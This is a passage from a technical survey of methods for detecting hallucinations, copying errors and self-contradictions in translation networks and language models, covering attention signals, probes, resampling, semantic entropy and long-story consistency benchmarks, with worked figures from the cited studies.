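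Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, examined attention in all six layers of the part of the network that writes the translation. Earlier work, including *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022), had used only the last layer. They measured how far attention would have to move along the source sentence to turn one attention pattern into another. In hallucinations, attention moved about a third less from step to step than in correct translations, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding of static contributions. This pattern was present from the first step, so a detector might be able to stop a bad translation early.

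| Attention signal (AUC) | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration on few source words | 93.7% | 62.9% | 56.8% |
| Return to the same source word | 95.7% | 67.2% | 50.8% |
| Difference from correct translations | 80.1% | 77.0% | 79.0% |

The third signal compares each translation's attention pattern with those of four correct translations of similar length. Concentration detected fully detached translations with an AUC of 94.6% when measured in the third layer but only 75.0% in the last layer, where it did worse than chance on the other two types.

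These results come from one German–English network. For *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), professional translators labelled the output of NLLB, a multilingual translation network, in 18 directions. Confidence was the most reliable internal signal for detecting hallucinated sentences, while the attention method from 2022 was close to chance. Contributions worked better than confidence for finding which words were wrong, and combining the two worked better still. Contributions were also best for finding omissions, because a source word that contributes little to any output word may be missing from the translation.

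The best signal depends on the error. Source contribution or static attention works best for complete detachment, confidence for many partial cases, and contributions for wrong or missing words. For repetition, the best attention signal came from comparing attention with that of correct translations, but this method may not transfer to another network.

### Language models

In a language model, the instructions, the source text and the output form one sequence. A detector can still estimate how much each part contributes to each new token. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, did this with LLaMA-2 and Tower, a version of LLaMA-2 trained further for translation. Each prompt contained five example translations, followed by the sentence to translate.

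In one case, Tower returned the translation from the first example word for word instead of translating the sentence it was given. The sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. But the first example tends to contribute more than the others in any case. In the models without training on translation pairs, it contributed the most of the five examples over 95% of the time. A detector therefore has to compare a contribution with what is normal for that model and position.

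*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) applied similar measurements to a language model's unfaithful Chinese–English translations. Its methods for reducing such errors spread the source contribution over more words early in the output. Xu and colleagues had found that the contribution was concentrated on few words in hallucinations.

A simpler measure is the total attention to the supplied context divided by the total attention to the context and the generated text together. If 0.3 of a token's attention goes to the context, 0.6 to the generated text, and the rest to the instructions, the ratio is one third. A low ratio might mean that the model is no longer using the context. But the ratio can also fall because there is more generated text to attend to, just as the source's contribution fell during translation.

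Onyshchuk and colleagues tried their concentration measure on news summaries, using the attention of T5, a pretrained network. It reached a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 72.1% for MiniCheck, even though they had chosen the measure's threshold on the test data, which favours it. They point out that a summariser can attend to the right words and still misuse them. This may have happened in the earlier summary that gave a woman's birth date as her date of death, since the date was in the source.

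A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden state and predicts a property of the text, such as whether the current statement is false. Developers train it on labelled examples without changing the language model. The detector built by Xu and colleagues is similar, but its nine inputs have known meanings. A probe may receive thousands of numbers and could learn to use anything in them that separates the training examples, including the answer's topic, length or format. High accuracy on similar examples therefore doesn't show that the probe detects falsehood itself.

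### Tests against surface cues

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the detector based on contributions reached an F1 of 81.2% for German–English and 86.4% for English–Chinese. A simple rule that counted repeated word sequences reached only 53.7% and 66.9%, so the detector was recognising more than repetitive text.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, developed a stricter test for detectors that are supposed to judge a model's reasoning. In one version, they replaced the final answer in each reasoning trace with the correct one, and in the other, they deleted the steps that stated the answer. The rest of the reasoning stayed the same, so a detector that relies on that reasoning should still separate good traces from bad ones.

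The tests covered seven existing detectors on questions about mathematics, science, causal reasoning and object tracking, using traces from five models. Several detectors performed very differently after the changes, so they had depended heavily on the final answer. Some compare the answers in several traces, and they lose their evidence when every trace ends with the same correct answer. The affected detectors may still be useful for finding wrong answers, but their original scores are poor evidence that they can judge the reasoning.

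Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector from simple features of the text, such as question marks, hedging words, step lengths and the vocabulary shared between traces. It does not check whether any step is valid. It was the most stable detector under both changes, and it matched or beat the existing detectors on unaltered traces.

All the detectors in this experiment used only text, not attention or hidden states, so the result doesn't show that probes have the same weakness. The same test would suit probes, though, because a probe that reads the hidden state at the end of a trace, for example, could easily detect the answer instead of the reasoning.

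### What the signals show about copies

A confidence threshold should catch short copies but miss long ones. In the earlier calculation, the first word of a copy had a probability of 0.01 and each later word 0.98. That gives a confidence of −4.6 for a one-word copy, −1.5 for a three-word copy and −0.25 for a 20-word copy. A correct translation that averages 0.7 per word has a confidence of −0.36 at any length, so the 20-word copy would score as safer than the translation.

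Some direct evidence supports both halves of this prediction. For long copies, Ott and colleagues measured near-certainty after the first few copied words. For short copies, HalOmi includes one English–Spanish translation that correctly left "Kemet." unchanged. Its confidence was only −2.76, low enough for the detector to flag it wrongly.

The same example directly measures source contribution on a copy. The source contributed 0.69, the most of any of the 11 examples that Dale and colleagues printed with it, while one full hallucination scored 0.23. The example is a single word and a correct copy, so it is weak evidence about untranslated sentences. But such sentences should also draw heavily on the source, and they should not look static, because each copied word probably depends most on the next word of the input.

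The labelled data do little to test this inference. Xu and colleagues excluded outputs that closely resembled the input when they collected their artificial hallucinations. The HalOmi annotators marked text in another language as incomprehensible, and the researchers discarded it, which probably removed most untranslated sentences. High scores on these data therefore do not show that a detector can find copies.

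Tower's copy of an example translation was easier to detect because the text came from the wrong part of the prompt. If Tower had copied the sentence it was supposed to translate, that sentence would probably have had a high contribution to the output.

Wrongly copied single words seem to behave differently from wrongly copied whole sentences. *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared an English–German network trained from scratch with one that started from mBART, a network pretrained to restore damaged text, which involves copying about 65% of the tokens. After 100 steps of translation training, the pretrained network still copied 89% of its output words. Copying can therefore come from pretraining even when the translation data don't cause it.

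By the end of training, only 10.8% of the pretrained network's output words were copies, but 27.6% of those copies were wrong, compared with 17.4% of the other network's copies. In one German output, the pretrained network left the English word "Marshal" untranslated.

Liu and colleagues reduced these errors by multiplying the probability of every word that also occurs in the source, except punctuation, by 0.7. If "Marshal" has a probability of 0.45 and its German equivalent 0.40, the penalty lowers "Marshal" to 0.315, so the model outputs the German word. A name with a probability of 0.95 falls to 0.665, and the model still copies it. The penalty lowered the share of wrong copies to 16.8%. This suggests that the model gave wrong copies lower probabilities than right ones, although Liu and colleagues did not report the two separately.

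### What the signals show about contradictions

For contradictions, the closest direct measurement is the 2019 unlikelihood experiment on dialogue. The ordinary network gave contradictory sentences a lower perplexity than consistent ones on the same subject, so a confidence detector would on average have rated the contradictions as safer. But the researchers supplied those sentences, and a model might be less confident in contradictions it generates itself.

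Contributions could in principle show how a contradiction arose. Suppose a summary says that a bridge opened in 1962 and later says 1974. If "1962" contributed almost nothing to the second date, the model probably guessed the second date without using the first. But a high contribution would not prove that the two statements agree. The contradictory sentence that changed 12 years in real estate to 15 repeated nearly all of the earlier sentence, so a model that wrote it would probably have drawn heavily on the earlier sentence.

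Signals built to find detachment from the context may even be misleading for self-contradiction. They treat heavy reliance on the generated text as a warning sign, but a model has to use its earlier statements to stay consistent with them. In a long answer, a detector that measures only the balance between context and generated text could flag a careful reference to an earlier statement and pass a new guess.

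A probe might be better at detecting contradictions if its training examples included them, since the hidden state at the second statement can carry information about the first. It would need the control that Nie and colleagues used for dialogue, which removes the earlier statement and checks whether the detector stops reporting a contradiction.

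## Detecting errors by asking the model again, 2023 to 2026

Users of commercial language models usually can't see the hidden states, and often can't see the token probabilities either, but they can send the same request several times and compare the answers. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact in question, and vary if it hasn't and has to guess.

Suppose a model gives someone's birth year as 1957, 1955 or 1960, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent answers agree with a probability of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so they disagree 62% of the time. Five answers include at least one disagreement about 97% of the time. But if the model always gives the same wrong year, comparing its answers cannot reveal the error.

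Disagreement also doesn't show which answer is wrong. If 1957 is correct, the model is right half the time, but a detector may still flag that answer because the others differ from it.

### Filling in the same blank twice

Mündler and colleagues use this idea to check a text one sentence at a time. In one example, ChatGPT had described the computer vision researcher William T. Freeman and written that he was born in the United States on August 15, 1955. The method has four steps:

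1. A small network extracts a relation from the sentence, consisting of a subject, a verb and an object.
2. The model receives the preceding text and the relation with its object left blank ("He; was born; _"), and writes a new sentence. Here it wrote "He was born in 1960."
3. A language model, which can be the same one, explains whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no.
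4. If the answer is yes, it removes the conflicting information from the original sentence, leaving only that Freeman was born in the United States.

Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's conflicting pairs, so removing the disputed detail is safer than choosing between the two versions.

The researchers tested the method on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects by four models. The share of sentences with a conflict ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and was 17.7% for ChatGPT. These figures depend on the prompt used to produce the second sentence. When the researchers asked ChatGPT only to continue the text, the rate was 5.1%, and when they asked it to rephrase the original sentence, the rate was 0.2%. None of these rates measures contradictions within a single text.

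Annotators found nothing online to confirm or refute the disputed information in 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions. A detector that looks facts up online would have had no evidence in these cases.

ChatGPT, used as the judge, detected conflicts with an F1 of about 80% on all four models' texts. Prompting the judge for an explanation before its verdict raised the share of conflicts it found in ChatGPT's text from 65.4% to 83.2%. GPT-4 found 82.1% of the conflicts in ChatGPT's text but only 65.7% of those in its own, where the differences were often more subtle.

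The revision step runs three times, and the program then deletes any sentence that the judge still flags. This removed between 76.3% and 89.5% of the conflicts. The highest share was for ChatGPT's text, which kept about as many informative facts as before. Deleting every flagged sentence at the start instead removed 94.8% of the conflicts but kept only 89.4% of the facts.

The method might also catch some self-contradictions between different places in the same text. Suppose a text gives 1962 as the year a bridge opened and later gives 1974. When the model fills in the later date again, its prompt contains the earlier one. If it now writes 1962, the new sentence conflicts with the one it replaces and the judge can flag the error, but if it repeats 1974, the contradiction goes undetected. Mündler and colleagues leave comparisons between different places in a text to future work.

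### Comparing a passage with whole samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, resampled whole passages instead of single sentences. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, then 20 more versions of each at a temperature of 1. Annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences in the original passages and found errors in 73% of them.

The researchers compared each original sentence with the 20 samples in five ways. One uses an entailment model and averages the probability of a contradiction:

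score = [P(contradiction with sample 1) + … + P(contradiction with sample N)] / N

This probability covers only the "entailment" and "contradiction" labels, not "neutral". In another version, ChatGPT labels each sample "yes" (0) if it supports the sentence and "no" (1) if it doesn't. If ten of the 20 samples support a birth year, the sentence scores 0.5. A true but minor detail can also get a high score in this version, because most samples may leave it out.

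In the table, precision is averaged over all levels of recall, and the correlation is between a method's score for a whole passage and the annotators' score.

| Method | Precision in finding false sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0% | – |
| GPT-3's least probable token in the sentence | 87.5% | 0.58 |
| Uncertainty of another model (LLaMA-30B) about the sentence | 80.9% | 0.36 |
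| Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0% | 0.58 |
| Questions answered from the passage and the samples | 84.3% | 0.61 |
| Word that is rarest in the samples | 85.6% | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 92.5% | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT's verdict | 93.4% | 0.78 |

The two best methods did better than GPT-3's own token probabilities, although they used only text. The samples were a fairly good substitute for outside evidence. When ChatGPT compared the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the correlation rose only from 0.78 to 0.86.

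Mündler and colleagues report that their detector is substantially more accurate than SelfCheckGPT, but they compared it only with the versions based on rare words, similarity and questions, not with the two strongest.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Different wording is not always disagreement. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a measure based on exact wording treats them as two. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if, given the question, each entails the other. The semantic entropy is

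SE = −P(c₁) log P(c₁) − … − P(cₙ) log P(cₙ)

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of samples in each group can replace them, with similar results. For ten answers that all mean the same, the semantic entropy is 0. If five give one birth year, three another and two a third, it is 1.03 (with natural logarithms). If all ten differ, it is 2.30.

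Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and simple mathematics. They drew ten answers per question and used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. The AUC here measures how well the method separates wrong answers from right ones.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 79.0% |
| Model's probability that its answer is true, given examples | 69.8% |
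| Entropy without grouping | 69.1% |
| Probe trained on hidden states | 68.7% |

Semantic entropy did about equally well on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. It needed no labelled examples, whereas the probe did worse on types of question that were not in its training data.

Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

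Long texts need an extra step, because two versions of a biography may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy over these answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

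### The cost of repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT needs fewer samples than the 20 used in the original experiment. With four, the correlation for ChatGPT's verdicts fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Comparing the passage with the samples can take more computation than generating them. Checking an average passage of eight sentences against 20 samples takes 160 verdicts. Each prompt contains a whole sample, so checking a passage of about 185 tokens takes roughly 30,000 tokens. The entailment model makes the same comparisons with much less computation.

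Mündler and colleagues generate only one new sentence per extracted relation, but their method also uses many tokens because each request includes the text so far. Descriptions by ChatGPT averaged 259 tokens. Detecting conflicts in a description took 79 times as many tokens, and revising it took 90 times as many. Together, the two steps cost about nine US cents per description at the time.

Computing semantic entropy from ten short answers takes between nine and 45 comparisons per question, each made in both directions. This is manageable for a single question, but checking a long text requires several questions for every claim.

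### Errors that never vary

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often this happens. They generated one answer with greedy decoding and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the first answer as a consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing.

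Nine Qwen and Llama models, with between one billion and 72 billion parameters, were tested on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than the smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The low temperature probably increased the number of errors counted as consistent, some of which might have varied at a higher temperature. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-word answer with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples repeat the error 21% of the time. At 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 repeat it 83% of the time.

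Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on both types of error, using four models. The table gives the range of AUCs across the models and the two sets of questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Token probabilities | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Probe with a second model added | 89–98% | 81–93% |

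Semantic entropy fails here by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which all the samples agreed. Its AUC can even fall below 50%, since correct answers sometimes vary and then look more suspicious than these errors. The results for detectors that use token probabilities or hidden states are more informative, because those detectors do not depend on disagreement between samples. Consistent errors were also harder to detect with these methods.

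Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer wrongly, and models can learn the same wrong answers from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 58% for semantic entropy on these questions, compared with 77% to 92% for probes. Noisy training data that repeat the same falsehood often enough can therefore make a model's errors harder to detect by resampling, whereas scattered falsehoods are more likely to leave the model uncertain.

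Input copying can be consistent too. If a translation model copies a sentence almost every time, its samples agree. If it copies only occasionally, most samples are translations, but an entailment model that handles both languages should classify the copy and the translations as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy would be close to zero in both cases. Comparing the samples' wording would reveal the occasional copy, but checking directly for overlap with the input is simpler and catches both kinds of copying.

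Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection. They designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors and argue that systematic ones have different causes and need different methods. Semantic entropy worked well in their tests, which suggests that a large share of the errors made by models of the time were arbitrary.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, a 2026 study of nine Qwen and Llama models, gives some support to resampling in newer models. It examined the step that determined each final answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong outputs, the correct answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 at that step. At a probability of 0.2, ten independent samples would include the correct answer at least once 89% of the time, so resampling should reveal disagreement in most of these cases. In the majority of wrong outputs, however, the correct answer had a probability below 0.2.

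Another approach uses a second model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of the first model's probe. This improved detection of consistent errors for all four models.

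Some of the gain may come from using a more capable checker. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 82.5%. Adding a three-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 84.5%, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 87.9%. The larger model's probe reached 87.4% by itself, so this approach could also work for a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable. It still needs labelled examples, and it can't help where both models have learned the same misconception.

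### The same answer for different reasons

Reasoning models write a long trace before their final answer, so samples can have the same answer but different reasoning. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of a model's four answers mentioned New York City, but the traces contained different and often false claims.

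Their method, RACE, starts from a formula for the combined uncertainty about the reasoning R and the answer A to a question Q:

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q)

H is entropy, and I measures how much information the reasoning and the answer share. If a model has four equally likely lines of reasoning that all end in "New York City", the entropy of the answer is 0, but the entropy of the reasoning is 1.39. A detector that compares only answers would miss this variation in the reasoning.

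RACE first uses a small language model to reduce each trace to the steps that lead to the answer. It then adds four scores:

- how strongly the steps of the main trace conflict with those of five sampled traces, with more weight on steps that matter for the answer
- how much the sampled answers differ, measured with SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that groups answers by numerical similarity
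- how poorly the main trace predicts the sampled answers
- the share of names in the full trace that are missing from the shortened one, as a sign of speculation.

These are some of the results (AUC) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| Model | Semantic entropy | SINdex | Full traces compared | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
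| QwQ-32B | 55.3% | 78.2% | 66.3% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 75.4% | 53.9% | 76.7% |

RACE was the best method in most of the tests, usually by a few points. Shortening the traces mattered a lot, because comparing full traces worked much worse than comparing answers. Semantic entropy did poorly, probably because its strict two-way entailment test separated long answers that agreed on the main point. SINdex did better with the same answers, so they did contain useful signal.

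Generating the main output and five samples together took 40% longer than generating the main output alone, and RACE's own calculations brought the increase to 49%. Running the samples in parallel reduces the time needed but not the amount of computation.

The results are weaker evidence about the reasoning itself, because Wang and colleagues labelled each case by whether the final answer was correct. The AUC therefore measures how well RACE finds wrong answers and doesn't cover bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. RACE also doesn't look for contradictions inside a trace. Its "internal coherence" score is based on missing names and doesn't compare the trace's statements with each other.

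### Results from 2026

The broadest recent comparison is Wang and Zhang's *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 24 methods that use only a model's text output. The tests covered four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. No method was best in all conditions, but methods that combined several signals did well in most. One of these, BSDetector, gives a weight of 0.7 to agreement between samples and 0.3 to the model's own assessment of its answer.

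Samples are especially expensive for reasoning models because each one includes a full trace. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, therefore studied how many are worth drawing. They used three open models with up to 30 billion parameters and 17 tasks, and had the models state their confidence in each answer. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The combined score is

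score = 0.5 × agreement + 0.5 × average stated confidence in the most common answer

If two samples agree and state confidences of 90% and 70%, the score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

| Signal (AUC) | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 70.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% |
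| Agreement, 8 samples | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both, 2 samples | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Both, 8 samples | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

Two samples scored on both agreement and stated confidence detected errors better than eight samples scored on either one alone. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone can't rank the many questions on which they agree. Stated confidence can rank those questions, and it is the only part of the score that can expose an error the model repeats in every sample, though it doesn't always do so. On law questions with eight samples, stated confidence had an AUC of 59.4% and the combined score had an AUC of 68.1%.

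Better prompts alone are unlikely to solve this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review and study of such methods, concludes that prompting does not consistently remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with sampling can help. *ChainUQ* (2026) combines a probe of the model's hidden states with signs of consistency in a single reasoning trace. This saves the computation needed to sample extra traces, but it requires access to hidden states, which most users of commercial models don't have.

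## Contradictions inside one long output, 2023 to 2026

A text of n sentences contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences that could contradict each other, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A 38-sentence article has 703 pairs, and a 9,000-word story with 600 sentences has 179,700. The dialogue detectors avoided most of this growth by comparing only a chatbot's latest line with its earlier ones.

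Even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms when it checks this many pairs. If it wrongly reports a contradiction in one of every 1,000 consistent pairs, it will flag at least one pair in about half of all consistent 38-sentence articles, and about 180 pairs in the story.

Many pairs of sentences in a long text also look contradictory but aren't. "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed" can both be true in a story that covers a year. Some contradictions involve three sentences. A text might say that a bridge opened in 1962, that the library beside it opened ten years earlier, and that the library opened in 1955. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. The 600-sentence story has almost 36 million sets of three sentences.

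A language model can read the whole text at once, but to find a contradiction it has to connect two passages that may be thousands of words apart. Resampling doesn't help much because it compares separate outputs rather than passages within the same output.

### Finding the inconsistent sentence

ContraDoc, a dataset that Li, Raheja and Kumar published in 2024, tests whether language models can find contradictions within a document. It has 449 documents with an inconsistency and 442 without, averaging about 38 sentences. The model has to decide whether each document contradicts itself and, if so, identify the one sentence marked as inconsistent.

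ContraDoc scores show how well a model might detect contradictions in its prompt, but they do not measure how consistently it writes. A model can fail in both ways when it summarizes an inconsistent source, by missing the contradiction and faithfully repeating both halves of it.

The original measure, the evidence hit rate, is the share of inconsistent documents for which the model's list includes every marked sentence. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, point out that a model could get a perfect score by listing the whole document. They add two measures:

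evidence precision = marked sentences in the list / all sentences in the list

evidence recall = marked sentences in the list / all marked sentences

If a document has two marked sentences and the model lists four, including one of the two, its precision is 25%, its recall is 50% and it scores no hit. A model that reports no contradiction gets zero on all three measures. If a model recognises 60% of the inconsistent documents and finds the right sentences in half of those, its overall hit rate is 30%. ContraDoc marks only one sentence per document, which makes it impossible to separate hits from recall, so Tan and colleagues made a version with two marked sentences per document.

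They also proposed a method called redact-and-retry:

1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and which sentences are responsible.
2. Delete those sentences and ask again.
3. Repeat until the model finds no more contradictions.
4. Show the model all the sentences it has listed, and have it keep only the truly inconsistent ones, but at least one.

Tan and colleagues compared redact-and-retry with asking once, combining several answers, and having the model criticise its own answer, using GPT-4o and a weaker model, Llama 3.2 90B. Redact-and-retry was at or near the top on every evidence measure, for both models and both datasets. No method was clearly best at deciding whether a document contained a contradiction. Redact-and-retry could hardly improve on asking once at this task, because it keeps the model's first yes or no even when the model has missed a contradiction.

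Deleting sentences can also remove the evidence of a contradiction. If the model lists only the half of a contradiction that the dataset doesn't mark, deleting it leaves the marked half consistent with the rest of the text, so the second reading can't detect the contradiction.

### ConStory-Bench

ContraDoc's documents are short compared with what language models can now write, so in *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts of four types. The model has to invent a story from a minimal setup, continue an opening, expand an outline, or connect a given beginning and ending.

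The checker uses o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. It scans each story with prompts for five kinds of error and extracts passages that seem likely to conflict. It compares these passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it quotes both passages, gives their positions and explains the conflict. Extraction keeps the number of pairs manageable, since 40 passages form only 780 pairs, but later steps cannot recover a passage that extraction misses.

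In one story, a character has blue eyes in paragraph 6, but in paragraph 17 he and his twin have matching emerald eyes. The quotations let a reader confirm such errors and can also expose false alarms. In another of the paper's examples, a narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, a decade before the millennium, and later says the hitchhiking has lasted about six years. The checker treated "decade" as the length of the travels, but both statements are true if the conversation takes place in about 1996.

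The checker's 19 types of error also go beyond self-contradiction, and include changes of tone, abandoned plot threads, and modern objects in a historical setting, such as an iPhone in Victorian London. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checker doesn't recognise deliberate contradictions, such as those that set up a surprise ending.

To test the checker, Tan and colleagues had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them and raised 72 flags that matched no planted error. Two professional web novelists found an average of 139. Their result is a poor guide to what a careful reader would find, because they were paid one dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. However, psychological research cited by Tan and colleagues does suggest that people tend to miss contradictions that are far apart in unfamiliar texts.

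The benchmark's main score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, calculated for each story and then averaged. The last column below instead divides a model's total errors by its total words.

| System | Average rate per story | Average length (words) | Errors per story | Total errors per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
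| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| DOME | 1.033 | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 did best by a wide margin, with a reported error in at most 9% of its stories. Rates above 3 errors per 10,000 words are harder to interpret because they all come from models whose stories averaged under 2,000 words, shorter than the prompt requested. One error in a 500-word story counts as a rate of 20, and the average gives that story as much weight as a full-length one. About 91% of LongAlign's stories had fewer than 1,000 words, and its rate falls by two thirds when every word counts equally.

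Small differences between the better models are uncertain too. The 72 unmatched flags in the validation test are 0.36 per story, about as many as the checker reported in total for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those flags may have been real errors that the writing model made by accident. The false-alarm rate must also vary between models, since the checker flagged only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5. Even so, a rate of about 0.5 could include many false alarms and miss many real errors. The ranking also depends on a single judge, made by the same company as the winning model.

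### Length, distance and uncertainty

The number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length. This fits better with a roughly constant risk in each new passage than with an equal chance of conflict between every pair of statements, which would produce about four times as many errors when the length doubled. The risk could be constant if, for example, a model occasionally generates a repeated detail without using the earlier mention. But the same pattern could also appear if the checker missed more contradictions in longer stories.

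Li and colleagues also recorded where each error began and ended. For six of the seven types they examined, the first statement came on average 20% to 24% of the way through the story and the conflicting one 34% to 49%. Conflicting statements about geography or dates were about 30% of the story apart, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Unexplained switches between first and third person usually happened within a few paragraphs.

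Most models made more errors when they had to invent the whole story. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made 0.80 errors per 10,000 words in these stories and 0.33 when it continued a given opening. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 0.67 and 0.39. This fits the argument that each invented detail is another chance for a contradiction. GPT-5 was an exception, with its highest error rate in stories whose beginning and ending were fixed.

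In two Qwen models, the average entropy, or uncertainty, of each next-token choice was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. It was 1.28 bits in those passages for both models, compared with 1.07 overall for the smaller model and 1.14 for the larger one, increases of 19% and 12%.

The Qwen models were somewhat less certain when they wrote contradictions. The 2019 dialogue experiment, which used sentences supplied by researchers, had indicated the opposite. Li and colleagues suggest that software could check a story whenever entropy rises above a threshold.

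The comparison doesn't yet show that such a threshold would work. Names, dates and numbers are hard to predict even when they are right, and contradictions often involve them. Passages with errors may therefore have high entropy because they contain details, not because the details conflict. A fairer baseline would use consistent passages with as many details.

### Answers that contradict their own reasoning

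A reasoning model's trace and final answer are part of the same output, so the model contradicts itself if the trace concludes that option A is right but the final answer is D. This contradiction is easier to locate than one in a story because the checker knows which two parts to compare. It can arise from the way developers train reasoning models.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, studied a seven-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about images and videos. It had first learned from worked examples. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and a program rewards the correct answers. The method, GRPO, gives each response an advantage:

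advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes every token of a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of four responses are correct, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Suppose one response argues for B but answers C, and C is correct. Its advantage is 1, so training reinforces the argument for B along with the answer. If another response argues correctly for C but answers B, training discourages its sound reasoning along with its answer. The reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't favour reasoning that supports the answer.

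The second case was far more common. Huang and colleagues tested Video-R1, a similar model, on the video benchmark MMVU and found that 18.4% of its responses combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, while 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer. Rewarding only the answer therefore penalises most of these mismatches, but it does not show which part of the response was wrong.

Two tests measured consistency. In the first, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer agreed with its trace. In the second, the researchers shuffled the answer options, gave the tested model its original trace, and checked whether it chose the same answer again.

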